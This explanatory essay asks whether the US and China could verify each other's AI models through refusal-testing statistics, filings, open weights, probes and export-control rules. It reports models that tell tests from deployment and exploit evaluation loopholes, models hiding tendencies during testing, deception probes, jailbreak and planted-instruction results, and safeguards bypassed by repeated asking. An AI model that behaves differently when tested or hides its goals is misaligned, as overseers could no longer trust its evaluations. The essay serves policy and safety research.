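| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

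The last three could provide some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The scheme also covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so a group running a stolen model on 50 chips would probably escape most of it.

If checkers had the declared model and a log of the chatbot's answers, they could pick logged answers at random, put the same prompts to the declared model and compare the results. If 1% of the answers had come from a different model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The checkers would have to allow for small differences in output between runs of the same model. They would also need to know that the log was genuine and complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted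 Processors* (2026) addresses that problem with fingerprints, short codes calculated from the data entering and leaving a cluster.

### What 1,000 refusals would show

Now suppose that testers know which model they have. They draw 1,000 questions at random from a large bank of dangerous ones, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is:

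(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Test result | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 300 | 1.0% |
| 0 failures in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0 failures in 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 15 failures in 300 | 7.6% |

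The last row shows the worst result that would still pass the refusal test in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard used for China's large-model filing, when the test uses the minimum sample size. A model with a true failure rate above 7% could pass.

The limit applies only to the kind of question in the bank. A thousand refusals about power grids provide no evidence about nerve agents, or about the same request hidden in a long programming task. The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,000 questions are 100 rewordings of each of ten requests, the model may respond to every version of a request in the same way, and 1,000 refusals could then be little more evidence than ten, which would only put the failure rate below 26%.

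Even a rate of 0.3% may be too high for a popular service, because it would mean 3,000 dangerous answers per million dangerous requests.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Asking more questions can't solve this, because a model that recognised the test could refuse 30,000 times in a row. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a tendency during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it.

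### What Chinese filings, tests and labels could add

China already has several things that might help, though its government created most of them for domestic supervision.

| Chinese asset | Which model? | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour in use | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing documents | Describe it, but only to officials | Include the company's test questions | No | No |
| Standard question banks | No | Yes, mainly for content | No | No |
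| Labels | Name the company, not the version | No | Can link an output to a service | No |
| Logs | Could support spot checks | No | Yes, if checkers can get them | No |
| Open weights | Yes, for the tester's own copy | Yes | Only by imitation | Yes |
| Interpretability tools | No | Can suggest new tests | Might reveal that a model recognises a test | Partly |

A foreign tester with the filing documents could compare the company's test questions and annotation rules with the model's behaviour. But the documents are confidential, and outsiders such as foreign customers can easily mistake the public filing number for a safety certificate. Pi and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure can create unwarranted trust.

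The CAC could make the filing number more useful with little effort by publishing a fingerprint of each filed model's weights. Changing a single parameter would change the fingerprint. A foreign laboratory that downloaded an open-weight model could then confirm that it had the version Chinese officials had tested. This would help much less with a closed service, whose users can't access the weights, and companies would need to supply a new fingerprint with every update.

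The question banks are useful mainly for their design. Two governments could write a shared, secret question bank about a danger they both fear, such as attacks on power grids, and use the Chinese standard's check for wrongful refusals.

*Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's set of interpretability tools, suggests a way to compare existing question banks. It records which of a model's internal features each question activates and treats the combined list as the bank's footprint. Two banks with similar footprints probably test similar abilities. In principle, countries could compare their banks by exchanging only the footprints, though someone would first have to establish that a footprint doesn't give away the questions.

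Labels are less useful for checking the claim about refusals. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update, from November 2025, found that watermarks and similar techniques can help researchers trace a model's outputs but are used inconsistently. A forbidden image found abroad with an intact Chinese label would be some evidence that the named service had produced it. Without a digital signature, though, a rival could forge the label to embarrass the company. The label also doesn't identify the model version, although a company could include the version in the optional security field.

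Logs are more promising because they record ordinary use. A Chinese auditor could draw 1,000 dangerous requests at random from a service's logs and tell a foreign government only how many the model had answered. The government wouldn't see any user's messages, but it would still have to trust the auditor and the company's assurance that the logs were complete.

### Open weights as a means of inspection

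Open weights are China's most useful contribution so far. Foreign testers can download a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek without asking permission and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't see their prompts or switch them to a safer model. They can also record and alter the model's internal activity, compare one released version with the next, and test how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards.

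Downloading an open-weight model doesn't show which model the company's own website is using. The website may also filter out a dangerous answer after the model has written it, so the raw model could fail a test that the service would pass. A different company might run the same weights with weaker safeguards. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) therefore urges policymakers to look in detail at how people deploy Chinese open-weight models. Developers also rarely publish their training data, which makes it harder to find the source of a fault.

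Openness also creates a risk. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), TC260 warned in version 2.0 of its safety framework that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but proposed only stronger assessment of security flaws in response.

The interpretability tools depend on this openness. Testers couldn't use the autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* on a closed model from another company. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train their own autoencoders instead of relying on Alibaba's.

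Simpler tools may work better than sparse autoencoders. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, cite several studies in which probes did better on practical tasks. They recommend internal evidence from linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training. Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn to recognise a state such as deception from a model's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another to see which part changes the answer.

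In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. How many of the flagged answers are actually deceptive depends on how common deception is. Suppose that 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them would also flag 999 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be deceptive. An inspector could use such a probe to choose which answers to examine, but its results would be poor grounds for accusing a company of deploying a deceptive model.

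### Tests that have already crossed borders

American and British agencies have tested Chinese models, and a Chinese organisation has tested American ones, without any agreement between their governments.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

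The agency isn't neutral, since its department also promotes American AI. But a gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be chance, and DeepSeek's weights are public, so Chinese researchers can repeat the tests and dispute the result. That makes the finding more credible than most claims about a rival's technology.

According to the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again. The usual refusal rate, which counts only first attempts, can hide this weakness. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, the pass mark in the Chinese standard, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks 14 times then has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time. Testers should therefore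 report both how often a model refuses the first attempt and how often it gives in after repeated ones.

Concordia AI tests models from both countries in its Frontier AI Risk Monitor. Its risk index combines a model's ability in a dangerous field with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the increase in the highest index recorded over one year:

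| Field | Increase in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

An index of this kind can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't changed, so the totals don't show that developers have become careless. The differences between companies are more informative. The GPT and Claude models had consistently low indices in all four fields, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later fell in some fields. The organisation is based in Beijing and gave the American models better ratings, so it is unlikely to be favouring Chinese companies.

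The 2026 results are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so different tests may account for some of the increase.

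None of this testing covers unreleased models.

### Secrecy laws and the October 2026 export controls

Chinese law makes it difficult to go further. Besides the approval rule for personal information discussed earlier, the Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. A safety institute is neither, but companies may not want to risk sharing data with one. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", which could include an unpublished report on a model's ability to attack computer networks. An engineer who gave such a report to a foreign inspector would be taking a serious personal risk. This greatly weakens the whistleblower layer in China, one of the few layers of verification that need no new technology.

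On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained at the time that the controls' effect on testing would depend on how the tester gets access.

| Form of access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
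| Technology that is already public | Not covered |
| New open release of restricted technology | Near-automatic licence |
| Joint research that uses foreign resources; work on international standards | Near-automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for a near-automatic licence |
| Restricted model on other servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Technology for AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Export banned |

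The draft would therefore allow every kind of foreign testing that takes place now. An obstacle would arise if a company agreed to let inspectors examine an unreleased model at a neutral facility in Singapore, because moving the weights there would probably count as an export. Officials would have to decide whether the exemption for joint research covered it.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, lists misuse of AI among the ministry's reasons for tighter control of AI exports, especially misuse of systems that write and modify malware on their own. Foreign testers worry about the same systems, but a Chinese laboratory might find it hard to share its methods for testing them, because technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI is on the restricted list.

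The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (roughly, "Announcement No. 48 of the commerce and science ministries") requires them to report the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The Chinese government will therefore know more about where Chinese AI technology goes, but the announcement gives foreign governments no access to the records.

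By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*, concluded that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* gives reasons for Beijing to keep such models, including goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and pressure on expensive American competitors.

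However, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests China may introduce different rules for models at different levels of risk. If so, the most dangerous models would probably be the first to close, and foreign testers would lose access to the models they most need to test.

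Chinese testers already have this problem with American models, because the leading models are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. American export policy also makes cooperation less attractive to Beijing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, 2026) names export controls and the blacklisting of companies as the main Chinese grievance, ahead of tariffs.

### Leaked capabilities and different ideas of "safe"

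Each government also fears that its rival will learn too much from a joint test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of working together: the research might make all AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create a chance for sabotage.

They judge that research on verification methods and shared protocols is less risky than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. A verification method confirms a claim that both sides already know, such as that a company trained its model on a particular dataset, while an evaluation tries to discover something new. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out how well it can attack networks, and their techniques could help a rival improve its own model.

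Verification has risks too. An inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a country that helped build a checking device could hide a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see.

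Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, could set a similar limit for AI. The company supplies its encrypted model and the tester its encrypted questions. Both sides inspect the program that will use them. The chip then runs only that program and releases a single signed result, such as "pass", so the tester never sees the model and the company never sees the questions. Huawei and Nvidia have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so neither government would yet trust one with its most valuable model.

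A shared testing method is of little use if the two sides want different answers from a model. An article in Lawfare describes China's large-model filing as a requirement for market entry and connects it with content standards. A model that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown might satisfy a Chinese assessor and fail an American test of honesty. American testing also has political content. The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often its models repeated what the US agency that ran it called inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives.

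This is a good reason to keep such subjects out of any joint test. Chinese and American officials can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make a nerve agent even if they disagree about history.

### Whether the two countries could check each other's models

Baker and colleagues are cautiously hopeful. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and they expect the layers to reinforce one another. They also think that severe shared dangers can quickly push rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Bucknall and colleagues cite another example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It did so because it too was safer if Soviet weapons had them.

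*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes starting with the smaller problem of checking whether an exported chip is where its owner claims. The time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Methods developed for export controls could later help to check wider agreements on AI.

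Sceptics reply that AI offers nothing so easy to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. Trained experts could check the readings against an objective standard, but interpretability can't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. Seth and Sankarapu add that the race to deploy, national competition and the convenience of simple tests encourage governments to settle for weak evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do.

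Some of this disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has a particular ability or shows a particular bias, but object when governments use such tests to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. If testers knew which model they were testing, they could use current methods to support the claim that the chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests like these, but not the claim that it would never help an attacker.

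The two sides differ more on whether inspection tools will improve fast enough, and for now the sceptics have the stronger case. Encouragingly, in a blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with interpretability tools clearly did better at finding a model's hidden objectives than a team without access to the model's data. But these teams had much more access than a foreign inspector would get, and Seth and Sankarapu conclude that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to verify such claims on its own. They also report that Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more practical work. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues found that the main alternative, testing models before release, has become less reliable.

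There is even less evidence on whether either government would admit inspectors or their devices. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. One episode suggests that chips will be a difficult place to start, because location tracking, which Washington would regard as verification, looked like espionage to Beijing. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips.

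A much smaller experiment would show whether the two sides are at all willing to cooperate. A Chinese and an American laboratory could ask the same open-weight model the same 1,000 questions about a danger both governments recognise, then compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal secrets or admit inspectors. Since the weights would be identical, any difference in scores would have to come from how the laboratories ran or judged the tests. They would need to resolve such differences before either could trust the other's results on a model it could not run itself.
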